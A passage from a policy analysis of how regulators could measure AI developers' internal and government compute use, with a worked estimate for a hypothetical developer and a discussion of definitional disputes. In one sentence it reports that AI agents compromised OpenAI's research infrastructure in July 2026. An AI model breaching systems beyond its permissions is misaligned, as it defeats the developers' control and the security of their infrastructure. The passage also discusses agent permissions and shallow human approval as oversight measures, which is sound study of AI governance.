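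Large private clusters are a more serious omission. A bank or a carmaker with several thousand chips may run open-weight models all day and still fall well below the cluster threshold proposed in 2024. A rule could require owners of more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips to declare once a year how many accelerator-hours they used to run downloaded models. Owners would have to keep job records, as most operators of large clusters probably do already.

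Even this limited rule could expose confidential information. Hospitals, law firms and newspapers often choose downloaded models because they don't want anyone else to see their patients' records, clients' papers or sources. A yearly total of hours reveals almost nothing confidential, but an inspector verifying it might ask for logs that contain prompts. The rule would need to bar inspectors from collecting prompts, but that would make false declarations harder to detect.

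Reporting rules could discourage research on open-weight models. Researchers run downloaded models partly because they can examine the parameters, remove safeguards to study the effects, and repeat an experiment after a company has withdrawn the model. A small university team with access to a large cluster might have to classify its experiments as training, inference or both. If a closed model's developer handled that paperwork for its customers, some teams would switch to it and lose the ability to look inside the model. Exempting universities would avoid this but leave another gap in the total.

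A statistical agency could instead survey a random sample of chip owners and promise, as such agencies normally do, to publish only totals and never pass individual answers to regulators. Owners would have less reason to lie or refuse, and most would never have to fill in a form. The estimate would have a wide margin of error, especially if a few large owners did most of the inference, so the agency should survey all the largest owners and sample the rest.

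## A worked estimate under different reporting rules

No single current or proposed report covers every kind of AI use, so an outsider would have to combine several. A hypothetical developer illustrates how much the outsider could learn this way. It has one million identical accelerators, which supply 24 million accelerator-hours a day, and uses them as follows.

| Use | Accelerator-hours a day | Share of the fleet |
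|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 9.6 million | 40% |
| Internal inference | 4.8 million | 20% |
| Commercial customers' inference | 7.2 million | 30% |
| Government inference | 0.72 million | 3% |
| Idle | 1.68 million | 7% |

Inference takes 12.72 million hours in total. Internal and government use account for 5.52 million of them, so the true non-market share is 5.52 / 12.72, or 43.4%. This leaves out independent open-weight use, which runs on other people's machines.

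### How realistic the example is

A fleet of one million chips is a reasonable size for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory used about 996,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, and Google DeepMind 1.58 million.

The example's division of the fleet is close to one in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 to support a scenario of very fast AI progress. The forecast's best guess is that a leading developer's computing in 2026 will be divided into training runs (40%), synthetic data (20%), research experiments (6%), research automation (4%), external deployment (28%) and monitoring (2%). If synthetic data and research automation count as internal inference, and external deployment as customers' use, the internal share of the two is 24 / 52, or 46%. The forecast has no category for government use or idle time, so the example's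 3% and 7% are invented.

Real companies also divide their compute differently, so the invented developer's non-market share of 43.4% is not an estimate for any of them. Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests that customers use less than a third of its compute, while OpenAI's customers used about half in 2025. If the invented developer moved 4.8 million hours from training to customers, they would use half its fleet too, and the non-market share would fall to 31.5%.

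### What an outsider could work out

An outsider who has only the risk summaries might know that the developer's agents write code and that engineers review it, but the non-market share could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If the outsider also knows the fleet's capacity, they can cap the total at 24 million hours a day, but they still can't tell who used those hours.

Subtracting the reported hours for all training and experiments leaves 14.4 million hours for inference and idle time. Those hours could all have gone to customers or all to the developer's staff, so the staff's share could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Existing compute thresholds would not help an outsider narrow that range, because *Beyond Training* finds that they all attach duties to training rather than inference.

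The range narrows once the developer reports its commercial inference. Customers used 7.2 million of the remaining 14.4 million hours, so non-market use could be anywhere from zero, if the chips were otherwise idle, to 7.2 million hours, or 50% of inference. If the developer also reports 1.68 million idle hours, non-market use is exactly 5.52 million hours.

| Reports available | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
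|---|---|---|
| Risk summaries | 0% | 100% |
| The above, plus capacity | 0% | 100% |
| The above, plus training and experiments | 0% | 100% |
| The above, plus commercial inference | 0% | 50% |
| The above, plus idle time | 43.4% | 43.4% |

The fourth row depends on the training figure, although that figure looks useless in the third row. If only capacity and commercial inference were known, non-market use could take up to 16.8 million hours, and the highest possible share would be 70%.

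The training figure also has to include experiments. If the invented developer reported only its final runs, the outsider could not separate its experiments from internal inference. If final runs took a tenth of the 9.6 million hours, roughly the proportion Epoch AI found at OpenAI, the other 8.64 million could be either. The share could then be anywhere from 0 to 66%, even if the developer also reported commercial inference and idle time.

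### Choosing the next report

Once capacity, training and commercial inference are public, a regulator could ask for one more figure. Idle time is the best choice in theory, because it would determine the share exactly. A figure for internal inference would narrow the range to between 40 and 50%, with government use accounting for the remaining uncertainty. A figure for government use would help much less, ruling out shares below 9% but leaving the upper limit at 50%.

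The idle-time figure is useful only because the outsider estimates non-market use by subtraction, which is sensitive to errors in the figures subtracted. If the training figure is 10% too high, the calculated share falls to 38.8%, and if it is 10% too low, the share rises to 47.4%. An error in the idle figure would likewise carry over in full to the estimate of non-market use.

A developer could instead report its internal, government and commercial inference directly. These three figures give 43.4% without data on capacity, training or idle time. A 10% error in internal inference would put the result between 41.2% and 45.5%, about half the spread that the same percentage error in training causes. The hardware reports would then serve as a check, since all the categories together can't total more than 24 million hours.

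The compute breakdown that Chan and colleagues propose comes close to this, but its category for external deployment would probably combine commercial customers with government agencies. An outsider would see 4.8 million hours of internal use and 7.92 million hours of external deployment. They could calculate the internal share, but not the non-market share unless the developer split the external figure.

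The non-market share also depends on the reporting period. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. If the invented developer paused for the same length of time and used 3 million of the freed hours each day to generate data, it could correctly report a non-market share of 54.2% for those two weeks or 45.4% for the full 91-day quarter.

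### How definitions change the answer

With every hour recorded correctly, people can still disagree about the share. The table shows the effect of changing one definition at a time.

| Definition | Calculation, in millions of hours | Non-market share |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5.52 / 12.72 | 43.4% |
| Government is an ordinary customer | 4.8 / 12.72 | 37.7% |
| Idle chips count as customers' use | 5.52 / 14.4 | 38.3% |
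| Customers' use on cloud partners' machines is included | 5.52 / 18.72 | 29.5% |
| Training attempts count as internal inference | 8.52 / 15.72 | 54.2% |
| Independent open-weight use is included | 10.52 / 17.72 | 59.4% |

Counting government use changes the estimate by less than six percentage points because the developer sells little to governments. For a company that depended on defence contracts, the choice to count it or not could matter more than any other.

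How to classify the idle chips is a smaller question. A developer might keep some of them free so that its chatbot doesn't slow down at busy times, and could argue that those hours count as customer use. It could equally be holding them for a training run that starts tomorrow.

Cloud partners also run the developer's models for paying customers, on machines outside the developer's fleet. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft served OpenAI's models with compute equal to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. The same proportion here would be 6 million hours a day. Including these hours makes sense when measuring how people use the developer's models, but not when measuring how the developer uses its chips.

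The hardest disagreement is over reinforcement learning, because the attempts a model makes during training are also inference. In the example, these attempts take 3 million of the 9.6 million hours of training and experiments, and they have no customer. OpenAI's pause in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, suggests that such attempts can pose risks like those of other internal use. There is a good case for including them if the aim is to measure how much AI use customers can discipline.

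Three million hours may be too few, because AI 2027 forecasts that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, will take 60% of the compute for training runs in 2026, which would be 5.76 million hours in the example. If all of it were reinforcement learning and 90% of the time went to generating attempts, the non-market share would reach about 60%.

The last row assumes that the developer has also released an open-weight model, which other people run independently for the equivalent of 5 million accelerator-hours a day. That would occupy about 208,000 chips around the clock. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so enough hardware exists for use on this scale. The resulting 59.4% applies to the developer's own inference and outsiders' use of its open-weight model combined.

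The estimate also depends on how "equivalent" is defined. The invented developer's accelerators are identical, but real fleets are mixed, and Epoch AI's method counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. If the developer's staff used GB200s and everyone else used H100s, conversion alone would raise the internal hours from 4.8 million to 12.1 million and the non-market share from 43.4% to 64%.

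Several changes can apply at once. Someone who treats governments as customers, adds the cloud partners' machines and assigns the idle chips to customers would get 4.8 / 20.4, or 23.5%. Someone who counts the training attempts and the open-weight use would get 13.52 / 20.72, or 65.3%. The two results are almost 42 percentage points apart, even if both people accept every recorded hour.

A survey could show whether open-weight use is 5 million hours or 50 million, and job logs could show how long the training attempts took. More data cannot settle whether a tax office is an ordinary customer, whether a training attempt is a use of the model, or whether the share should describe a company's chips or its models, because these are choices of definition. A regulator could choose one definition for the headline figure and require developers to report the disputed categories separately. A reader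 who disagreed could then move the 0.72 million or the 3 million hours to another category and recalculate the share.

### Hours and the importance of decisions

The number of accelerator-hours a task takes depends on model size, output length and software efficiency, none of which measures what is at stake. Suppose one of the developer's agents uses ten accelerator-hours to compare two research plans, and managers follow its advice by committing 100 million accelerator-hours to a training run. Those ten hours are less than a millionth of the day's inference. On the same day, another model might use a million accelerator-hours to remove duplicate pages from training data.

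OpenAI's records suggest that real use is also uneven in this way. The company sorted its researchers' agent use into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens that agents produced. The total alone would not show whether that fraction had doubled.

Chan and colleagues propose a separate measure for this, a short survey that researchers would answer whenever they made a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a model. They would record whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Companies would first have to define which decisions count, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's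 feasibility as low to moderate and its sensitivity as high.

A list of the actions that AI may take without human approval would be easier to produce, since companies already have to set permissions for their agents. It could show, for example, that an agent is allowed to start a training run but not to release a model. But the list may overstate how much control people have in practice, since a manager might approve every request within two seconds.

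The non-market share could fall even as AI takes on more important decisions. AI 2027 forecasts that synthetic data will take five times as much compute as research automation in 2026. At that ratio, the invented developer would spend 4 million of its 4.8 million internal hours on synthetic data and 0.8 million on research agents. If a more efficient model halved the compute needed for the data, and the developer used the freed chips for training, the non-market share would fall from 43.4% to 32.8%. In the same month, the developer could let its research agents decide which experiments to run without increasing their 0.8 million hours.
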